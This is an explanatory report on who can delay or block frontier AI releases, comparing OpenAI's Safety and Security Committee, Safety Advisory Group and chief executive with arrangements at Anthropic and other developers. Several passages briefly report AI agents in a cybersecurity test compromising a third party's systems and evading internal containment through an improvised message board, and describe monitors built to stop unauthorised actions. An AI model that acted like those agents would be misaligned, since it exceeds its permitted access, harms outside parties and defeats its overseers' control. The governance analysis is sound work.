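# Who can stop an AI release: board safety committees and embedded safety teams

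## What it means to have authority over an AI release

Safety authority is the power to change, delay or prevent the training, internal use or release of an AI model on safety grounds. Companies that develop advanced AI models give this power mainly to a committee attached to the board of directors, which reviews what management brings to it, and to teams of technical staff, who test the models and help build them.

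AI companies began to publish policies on severe risks from their models in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR. Nine of the twelve name conditions under which they will hold back a release, and eight name conditions for halting development. Someone must have the authority to invoke these conditions, and the companies differ a good deal on who that is.

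### The path of a release

*Managing frontier AI risk*, by ChatGPT developer OpenAI, divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. Safety tests run throughout. Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing for release in the summer of 2026, shows where people can intervene along this path.

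Training comes first. Developers feed a model large amounts of text and then, in a phase called reinforcement learning, set it tasks and reward the attempts that succeed. Someone can refuse to start a training run or halt one in progress. That summer, AI agents in a cybersecurity test compromised a third party's systems, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, as it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held back some larger runs for longer while it wrote stricter security requirements. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable.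 Under such a rule, nobody would need to order a pause, because the run could not continue without the documents. OpenAI was still working on the framework at the time.

Next, or often at the same time, the company's own staff start using the model, for instance to write code. The model can do harm even before it is released, because thieves can steal it or it can attack systems it can reach from inside the company. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and from then on it required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. OpenAI also kept many Astra workloads paused until staff had moved them to more secure environments.

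AI companies have different kinds of rules for using their own models internally. Under Google DeepMind's policy, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a governance body must judge the safety argument adequate before a model that could greatly speed up AI research is deployed internally at large scale. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a looser rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits it to publishing a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones, so readers learn of the decision to use the model after the company has made it. At both companies, a safety body with power only over public release could act only after decisions about internal use had been made.

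Testers measure what dangerous things a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. They may have no right to cancel a release, but their results determine what everyone else must do under the company's rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of that material might have been in Astra's training data, so the testers built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra far outperformed its predecessor on this set and also used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment led by experts, it took control of a computer through a browser that had opened an HTML file. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the "Critical" threshold, the higher of two in its policy, and this finding made stronger safeguards compulsory both during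 development and before release.

The release decision then depends on residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures bring it down. Someone has to judge what is acceptable, and at OpenAI the chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates make it. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, has delegated the decision to the chief scientist. Naver, a South Korean internet company, is unusual among the companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in leaving the final decision to its board or risk management committee.

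A company can delay a release or limit access to the model instead of simply approving or blocking the release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It then planned a launch in which only a small group of testers could at first use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

After release, a company can still block users, restrict functions or withdraw the model. For Astra, OpenAI planned automatic monitors that stop a task when the model appears to be acting without authorisation. These controls work only while the company keeps the model on its own computers. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can run a copy and nobody can recall the copies. The decision to release an open-weight model is therefore close to the last chance to intervene.

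### Degrees of power

A safety body can have anything from a right to hear the news to a right to withhold permission.

Being informed is the weakest of these powers. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's periodic risk reports, then send them to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company. A body with advisory power gives advice before the decision, but the decision-maker may ignore it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders "can approve or reject these recommendations".

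Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more power to act on it. At Amazon, the team that tests for dangerous capabilities must report any result above the company's threshold to the senior vice-president for model development, the chief security officer and the lawyers. The team cannot stop the launch, but its report prevents those executives from later claiming they were not told.

A power to delay a release is harder to classify, because its strength depends on who decides when the delay ends. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved (OpenAI, 2025). If the committee decides when they are resolved, it can hold a model back indefinitely, which is close to a veto. If management decides, the delay may last only a week.

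A body with a veto can refuse a release, and the people it refuses cannot overrule it. It still has to act, because a release goes ahead if nobody objects. A body whose approval is required has a stronger position, because the people who want the release must get its agreement first. Anthropic's board and trust have this stronger position in one situation. Both must explicitly approve the risk report if the company justifies going ahead largely on the ground that its models add little to the risk that other developers already impose. Management's argument therefore determines whether these two bodies have the most authority on the scale or the least.

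### Default and override

Two procedural details, the default and the override, can matter more than any of these labels. The default is what happens to a release if the safety body says nothing. An override is a decision by a higher body or person to go ahead despite an objection.

A hypothetical company plans to launch a model on Friday. Its Safety Review Panel, made up of five respected scientists, receives the test report late on Wednesday. One result suggests that the model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, but the sample was small and the panel wants a week to repeat the test. If the company's rule is that launches proceed unless the panel objects by Thursday evening, the model is released, because the members have a doubt but no finding and so file no objection. If launches require the panel's signature, the same doubt is enough for the members to hold the model back.

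Suppose the second rule holds, the repeat test confirms the danger, and the panel refuses to sign. A chief executive who can override the refusal by email may launch the model the same afternoon. If only a recorded vote of the board of directors can override it, the chief executive has to persuade people who have the test result and whose names will go on the record.

OpenAI has made stopping the default response to certain alerts in one part of training. When its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule covers individual runs and tests, and it would be much harder to follow for a commercial launch that customers are waiting for.

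The effect of a voting rule also depends on the default. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out that a body which needs a large majority or a high quorum may be unable to adopt some decisions, which biases it towards inaction. Inaction blocks a release if the body must sign off on it, but lets the release through if the body must object to stop it. They also describe a middle course on overrides, in which the company's directors may overrule the ethics board only by the same voting majority that it reached.

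### Where a body sits and whether its decisions bind

An advisory committee gives recommendations that the decision-maker may reject. An oversight committee is a board committee that can demand information and require or reverse management decisions. An embedded safety team consists of employees of the organisation developing the models, who test them and build safeguards.

A body's position in a company does not determine whether its decisions bind, though people often contrast committees with embedded teams as if it did. A committee of directors may only read reports, while employees several levels below them may have a binding say. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member whose duties include approving relevant decisions on development and deployment. NVIDIA describes separate risk management teams with authority to intervene in development timelines and product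 launches.

Schuett and colleagues consider it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make the decisions of a body inside the company legally binding. An external board can have a contract that obliges the company to comply, but it cannot force compliance. The worst legal consequence of a breach is liability under the contract, which a company with enough at stake could decide to accept.

Two terms describe the gap between what the rules provide and what happens. Formal authority is the right to decide under rules or contracts. A board that may dismiss the chief executive, for example, has formal authority over that post. Real authority is effective control over the organisation's decisions, whoever holds the formal right. Engineers whose test results everyone accepts without checking can have real authority without the right to decide anything. This possibility is central to the theory of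 organisations developed by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole.

In the best-known example in AI, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, Altman was back and most of the directors behind the dismissal were on their way out (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The reasons for the dispute remain contested. The directors plainly had the right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the decision last a week.

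### Four questions to ask of a safety body

The first thing to find out about a body that can block a release is whether anyone can overrule it, quickly or slowly. Schuett and colleagues note that senior managers or directors can disband an internal body. An executive who cannot reverse a refusal may also be able to reorganise the people who made it.

A body's authority over a release depends on what it knows and when. Management can withhold or delay information, or hide the important part in a long document. Staff inside the company have better access, through colleagues as much as through formal reports. Timing matters as much as access. Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. The board's members could object only after the announcement, and nine of the eleven resigned.

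A company that appoints or pays the people who oversee it can favour agreeable people or use the money as leverage. Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried to reduce this influence over the Oversight Board that reviews its decisions on users' posts. It funds a trust several years in advance, and the trust supports the board. Employees on a safety team lack this protection because their salaries come from the company whose launch they may want to stop.

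A final question is whether the body has ever stopped a release. A record with no refusals is hard to interpret, since developers may fix problems early because they expect a refusal. Refusals also need scrutiny, because some cost a company almost nothing. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes a harder test for investors: whether the authority to pause a release still holds when the company misses a revenue target.

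## Who can stop a release under the labs' own rules

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a model, but a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can stop the release. The chief executive's power comes from the *Preparedness Framework*, a policy that OpenAI wrote and can change. The committee's power is harder to remove because it comes from agreements that OpenAI made in October 2025 with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, when they allowed the company to restructure.

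### How OpenAI's safety committee gained its powers

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, so its role was advisory. Six of its nine original members worked for OpenAI: Sam Altman, who was chief executive and a director, the chief scientist, and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security (OpenAI, 2024). The other three were outside directors. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined the board and the committee in June, after which OpenAI employees held six of the ten seats.

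A clear advantage of this membership was that the people responsible for the safety tests could explain them directly. But it also meant that Altman, alongside five people who worked under him, was advising the board on whether to restrain his own decisions.

The committee began with a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes and recommended, among other things, independent oversight, which OpenAI adopted on 16 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the SSC became a board oversight committee with a new chair, Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members listed were Nakasone; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The list did not include Altman or any employee.

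Company leaders were to brief the new committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee would also receive reports on models already in use and meet regularly with safety and security staff. Its most important new power was to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board". This could mean that either body could order a delay on its own, or that the committee needed the board's agreement. If it needed agreement, the other directors, including Altman, could vote down a delay the committee wanted. On either reading, a launch would go ahead by default, because the announcement did not require the committee's approval for a launch.

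### What the attorneys general secured

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates who consider the restructuring a loss for the public, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained in exchange for it. The coalition has also tracked OpenAI's compliance with them.

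The SSC is now a committee of the Foundation's board. It oversees how the company develops and deploys models, and it can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a release. It also has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair sits only on the Foundation's board but may observe meetings of the company's board.

A right of approval could be much stronger than the earlier power to delay. If every major release needs the committee's consent, the committee can block a model by not responding. But the committee may instead review only the releases it chooses, and the rest go ahead without its consent. Outsiders cannot tell which arrangement applies, because OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

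The scope of the right is equally uncertain. It covers actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI has not publicly explained what that includes. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If managers decide what counts as a safety matter, they also decide when they need the committee's approval.

The committee has used its power at least twice, according to Kolter's May 2026 testimony in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman.

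Another concession requires the company's own directors, on safety and security matters, to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and to disregard stockholders' financial interests. A director would therefore break the rule by voting to release a worrying model because a delay would lose customers.

It would be hard to prove such a breach, because the mission can support very different decisions. A director could sincerely argue that an early release benefits humanity by giving doctors or computer security teams a better tool. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes statements of purpose from all three companies, and those of Google DeepMind and Anthropic are similarly broad. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page that grades OpenAI on its promises, complains that the company dropped explicit references to safety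 from its mission statement during the restructuring. Not For Private Gain still lists keeping the mission unchanged as a commitment that OpenAI has met.

### Who could overrule the committee

According to Not For Private Gain, the agreements give neither the chief executive nor the company's board a right to overrule the SSC. If the company's directors defied the committee, the Foundation could replace them, because its Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint directors and the power to remove them.

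The Foundation's board could more easily weaken the committee. It defined the committee's authority in a unanimous written resolution, and a board can normally change the membership of its own committees. The agreements limit what the board could do, since they require the SSC to exist and to have certain powers. They would offer less protection against a gradual change, such as replacing a demanding member with a more agreeable one.

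The attorneys general do have some ways to monitor the Foundation and the company. Leaders of both must meet regularly with the attorneys general's staff, and the California attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a reduction in the rights of its special shares. This notice requirement does not cover changes in the SSC's membership.

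OpenAI is reportedly planning a stock market listing for 2027 or sooner, which could put more pressure on the arrangement. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation would keep its control over directors and the SSC would keep its contractual rights. The Foundation would have to approve in writing any new class of stock with votes on directors, so the company could not dilute the Foundation's control without its consent.

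### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation's directors are supposed to oversee the company, but nine of the eleven also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. If the company's board backed a release and the SSC wanted to stop it, those nine would have a stake in both sides of the dispute.

OpenAI could reply that the conflict is smallest on safety, where the directors of both boards must put the mission first. Directors who sit on both boards may also learn about problems earlier than outsiders would. But the arrangement still depends on these directors setting aside commercial interests in safety decisions when they must weigh those interests in other decisions. The agreements require them to take annual training on their duties to each board.

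Until September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October to add a second such member. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano also joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

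Christiano is the committee's second member with deep technical knowledge and has long taken catastrophic risks from AI seriously. Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. To avoid a conflict of interest, Christiano will stay out of all the center's model evaluations and any matter there that concerns OpenAI.

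The appointment met the deadline but left most of the overlap in place. In July OpenAI had appointed two other directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card* also notes that D'Angelo has held personal equity in the chip company Cerebras. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the restructuring agreement.

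Altman is the only director who works for the company, so under a narrow definition most of the board is independent. The agreements require an independent majority but let the company's board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence.

### A committee without known staff

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works for the committee full time. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking and general operations, and in September it still had no chief executive.

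Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, was asked in testimony whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He indicated that it did not, described it as a "grantmaking organization", and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Critics regard this testimony as revealing, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the question was about research and a committee can oversee a company without doing its own research. The committee would still need people who can read a test report and notice what is missing.

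The company must provide the Foundation with staff and resources free of charge. The contract governing this support is not public, so the company may have lent staff to the SSC without announcing it. Borrowed staff would help with the workload but might hesitate to challenge managers they will later return to.

The committee has no staff of its own, so it depends heavily on what the company tells it. It can demand reports, but its members must first know there is something to ask about. When the Hugging Face incident occurred in July 2026, OpenAI's agents had been using an improvised message board inside the company since May. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the SSC about these earlier containment failures. The company has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation.

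### The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive

Before a release reaches the SSC, it goes through an internal process that OpenAI set out in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. The process covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

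Staff first run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. This goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can find that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or it can ask for a deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report, which describes how the model could cause severe harm, what protects against each possibility, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. For a model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon, the report might argue that the model refuses such requests even when users try to trick it, and that monitors would catch anyone who succeeded. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient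 and propose stronger ones.

Under Appendix B of the framework, the chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The same person appoints the SAG's members to renewable one-year terms and chooses its chair, who can make decisions for the whole group.

The SAG cannot block a release by withholding its opinion, either. OpenAI's leaders can decide without it, and the appendix states that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". If the SAG is still waiting for a repeat test on the day of a launch, the chief executive may go ahead. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

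The SAG has more influence over the findings that come before the decision. It approves the descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm, and it settles doubts about whether the framework covers a particular model. Once the SAG finds that a model has crossed a threshold, the framework requires safeguards. To avoid them, a chief executive would have to reject the finding or accept the risk despite it.

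Other OpenAI employees could find out if the company overrode its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). They may request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information, and may report suspected violations. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for going ahead with major releases. These measures don't stop a launch, but they make it harder to override the SAG quietly.

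The SAG also depends on the staff who do the testing, and the status of one important team is disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### How the board can reverse a decision

Appendix B of OpenAI's framework lets the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) review the chief executive's decisions and demand reports and information, but only "the Board" can reverse a decision or order a different course. When OpenAI wrote this in April 2025, it had one board, and the SSC was a committee of that board. OpenAI now has two boards, and the framework does not specify which one can reverse the chief executive's decisions.

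The agreements with the attorneys general partly solve this problem, because they allow the SSC itself to halt a release. But anyone who read only the *Preparedness Framework* would conclude that the committee can only review and that any action is up to the board. In a dispute the day before a launch, uncertainty about which document applies would favour whoever wanted to proceed.

The board can also use its power to reverse a decision only after the chief executive has made it. A reversal before launch works as well as a veto, but one made a week after launch would not undo any harm from that week, and would achieve little if the model's weights had been published.

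The chief executive also has the final say over changes to the framework. The SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the same process as a release. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the SSC would approve a new, integrated safety framework. The *Preparedness Framework* that followed does not mention this approval, although the board's general power to reverse decisions presumably covers amendments.

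### A rule that is meant to halt development

The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development of any model at the Critical threshold, even if no one objects, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI wrote the rule, it had no model at that threshold, and it expected to update the framework before it had one.

Astra was the first to reach that point. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, listed new controls, including isolated test environments and stronger encryption for the model's weights. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

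Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising controls that the framework should already have contained. A defender could answer that the rule requires a halt only until the company specifies its safeguards, and that OpenAI specified them at once. The critics have the better argument about the rule's purpose, because a standard written under pressure to resume work constrains a company less than one written beforehand. The rule's wording allowed this by letting OpenAI, which wanted to continue, decide which safeguards would be sufficient.

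OpenAI's announcement also does not identify who decided to pause the work or what could continue. The decision could have come from the chief executive on the SAG's advice, the security staff, or the SSC. The episode is evidence that OpenAI will slow down under its own rules, but outsiders can learn little from it about which body had the power to make the company slow down.

On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach than the current version of its *Preparedness Framework*. It had promised to review the framework at least once a year, and in September 2026 the version in force was 17 months old. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power required.

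### The framework OpenAI wrote for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), the policy serves as OpenAI's official account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, it serves as the public summary of the company's safety and security framework.

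Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it fails to follow the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The *Preparedness Framework*, however, is largely voluntary, so the company can more easily ignore any power to stop a release that appears only there.

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down version" of the older one. The most important omission is the rule that halts development of a model at the Critical threshold. The newer document also leaves out the SAG's responsibility for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether its safeguards are sufficient. It applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only in some cases that involve a model evading oversight.

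The coalition overstates the difference between the older framework's commitment to outside testing and the newer framework, under which OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts. The older commitment applies only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants such testing and if it is available and feasible, so the company already had plenty of discretion. The newer framework is stricter in one respect, the range of harms it covers. It includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the scale of harm in the *Preparedness Framework*, and harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which the older framework leaves to other policies.

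In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and it did not present the newer framework as a replacement. The newer document refers readers to Appendix B for how the company makes release decisions. It is unclear whether that reference makes Appendix B enforceable under SB 53. Even if it does, the procedure in Appendix B gives the chief executive the final decision.

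The SSC has only a small role in the newer framework. OpenAI's legal department manages changes to the document, and the company presents the important ones to the committee "for oversight". The committee's power to halt a release is not in the framework. It comes from the agreements with the attorneys general, so it would be up to them and the Foundation to respond to a breach.

### What the legal requirements add

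OpenAI's account of its legal duties deals more with documents and which company is responsible than with who can veto a release. OpenAI assigns compliance with SB 53 to its American operating company and with the EU code to OpenAI Ireland Limited. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk, the EU's term for the most serious dangers, for European purposes. The framework does not state whether they could block a release in Europe that the chief executive had approved.

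OpenAI must also record why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and when that judgement might no longer hold. It reports the results of its assessments for each model the framework covers. For its most capable models in Europe, it decides every six months whether the report needs an update. It assesses the framework at least once every twelve months and publishes important changes within 30 days.

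These duties can help someone who wants to stop a release. A safety officer can point out that the company has not finished its assessment, or that the evidence contradicts the reasons it is about to record. But the duties alone do not give the officer authority to block the release. If the chief executive judges the risk acceptable and the company properly documents that judgement, the release can go ahead.

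After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to strengthen SB 53 with measures including independent audits and requirements for shutting models down. *OpenAI Report Card* does not accept the request or the company's reforms as a substitute for binding rules, since the reforms remain voluntary. California's attorney general is investigating the incident, and in October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents on safety incidents. Such inquiries can lead to penalties for a bad decision or discourage the next one, but they usually begin after the damage has occurred.

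### How Anthropic and other developers divide the decision

Anthropic's rules give one member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a firmer role than OpenAI gives its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The officer approves certain decisions, while OpenAI's chief executive can proceed without hearing from the SAG.

Above management, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt any release on safety grounds, whereas Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust usually only receive the risk reports. The trust also elects members of the board, which gives it influence over who runs the company, but an election is too slow to stop a launch that is a week away.

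Anthropic needs approval from the board and the trust only when its case rests largely on the risks other developers already impose. OpenAI has a similar rule that lets it adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

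Anthropic brings more people into the decision, while OpenAI sets conditions on what its usual decision-makers may do. OpenAI's conditions are more specific, but its chief executive judges whether the company has met them. Anthropic's board and trust can refuse a release, provided management admits how heavily its case relies on competitors' behaviour.

Executives make the final decision at most other developers with published rules. Google DeepMind's governance body can withhold approval of some internal uses, while Amazon's testers can only report what they find.

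### The bodies and their powers

| Company | Body or person | Role | Strength of the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Reviews safety decisions, demands information and can halt a release | Oversight, with a right of approval whose exact scope is not public |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation board | Appoints and removes the company's directors | Control over the company's board; nine of eleven members sit on both boards |
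| OpenAI | Chief executive or designee | Accepts residual risk and decides on release | Final within management; the SSC can halt the release |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Assesses dangers and safeguards, recommends what to do | Advisory; the chief executive can reject the advice or decide without it |
| OpenAI | Board of OpenAI Ireland Limited | Oversees systemic risk for EU purposes | Oversight; no stated power to block a release |
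| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves risk reports and relevant development and deployment decisions | Approval |
| Anthropic | Chief executive | Approves risk reports with the Responsible Scaling Officer | Approval |
| Anthropic | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receive risk reports | Information in most cases; both must approve if the case rests largely on risks from other developers |
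| Google DeepMind | Governance body | Judges the safety argument before some large-scale internal uses | Approval for the models the rule covers |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or delegates | Decide on release | Final decision |
| Amazon | Dangerous-capability testers | Report results above the threshold to senior executives | Escalation |
| Cohere | Chief scientist | Decides on release | Final decision, delegated by the chief executive |
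| Naver | Board or risk management committee | Decides on release | Final decision |

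## The case for a board-level committee

A safety officer who wants to stop a release has to refuse the chief executive, who controls the officer's job and budget. Supporters of board-level committees argue that only people who do not report to the chief executive can reliably refuse. They add that a board can bind the whole company, and that courts and regulators can enforce a board's duties. At OpenAI, the chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can reject its advice. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is part of the Foundation's board, where the chief executive has only one of eleven votes.

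In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose changing corporate law to require AI startups to have a board safety committee. They examined OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, each of which had created an unusual corporate structure to pursue a public purpose while taking investors' money. If the law required a safety committee, a company could not abolish it when it became inconvenient.

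### How companies have weakened their safety teams

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team's leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, both left the company in May 2024.

When Leike resigned, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". People familiar with the team told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that its computing budget never came close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The researchers needed the chips for experiments they were running at the time, so it would have helped them little if OpenAI had answered that more than three of the four years remained.

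Leike's complaint went beyond computing power. According to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024), he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities and accused it of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team that month and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Less than ten days later, it announced the first version of the SSC, with Altman as one of its leaders.

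Superalignment did long-term research and did not decide on releases, so closing it took away no one's veto. The closure is better evidence of how easily management can weaken a safety team. Management can turn down a team's request for chips without announcing it publicly, and the team can only complain to the people who turned it down.

OpenAI has broken up other teams since. According to 2026 testimony by former employee Rosie Campbell, reported by the local news site Piedmont Exedra, the company said at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve its AGI Readiness team. The team had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for much more capable AI. In September 2024, OpenAI formed a Mission Alignment team to promote its founding purpose. It disbanded that team in February 2026, moved the six or seven members to other jobs and called the change a routine reorganisation.

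Joshua Achiam, who led Mission Alignment and then became OpenAI's chief futurist, had left by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three others had also left by then: Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year. They left around the time of the disputed report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team.

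Microsoft's ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles, had about 30 members at its peak in 2020. The newsletter Platformer reported that a reorganisation in October 2022 cut the team to about seven people and that Microsoft laid off the remaining members in March 2023, while it was rushing to put OpenAI's models into its products. Microsoft replied that it still had an Office of Responsible AI, which set its rules, and that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI there and in product teams.

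Both companies say the work continues elsewhere, and this may well be true. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified in court in May 2026 that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI and that other teams have taken over some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness did (Lopatto and Field, 2026). Two hundred people can do far more testing than a team of seven, but management can still reorganise all of them without asking anyone outside the company.

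OpenAI has less freedom to change the SSC. Its agreement with California's attorney general requires OpenAI to give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, according to a passage quoted in the comments on Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026). Companies have ignored and dissolved committees too, but a public official would at least hear of OpenAI's plan before it took effect.

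### Authority over the whole company

A team that tests models usually gets involved in a release after others have made the decisions that create pressure to launch. If the sales department promises customers a model by June, testers who find a problem in May must argue against a date they didn't help set. A board can intervene earlier because it sets the company's priorities and can replace its senior executives.

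Schuett and colleagues identify four areas in which an ethics board could advise the directors on such early decisions: research priorities, plans for making money, partnerships, and fundraising or mergers. They mention that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted. A safety team could have applied the new level of risk or protested against it, while Google's directors could have rejected it for every team.

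A committee with power over individual releases also gives a board a milder option than firing the chief executive. When OpenAI's directors removed Altman in November 2023, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned, as Fan and Nguyen recount. Most of the directors lost their seats. Employees might also revolt over an order to hold back one model for a month, but they would have much less reason to, because the order would threaten fewer people's jobs and shares and the directors could point to a particular test result to explain it.

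### Duties that others can enforce

Employees on a safety team owe their duties to the company, so if management overrules them, outsiders usually have no legal claim on their behalf. Directors of a charity, however, have a legal duty to pursue its mission. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, the attorney general can sue them if they don't.

In a November 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer explained why it matters that the SSC belongs to the nonprofit. Whitmer founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan. That plan, announced in December 2024, would have left the nonprofit as a minority shareholder. The attorneys general have much more authority over charities than over ordinary companies, so under the plan they would have lost most of their influence over the business.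 Because the nonprofit kept control of safety decisions, the attorneys general kept influence over those decisions too.

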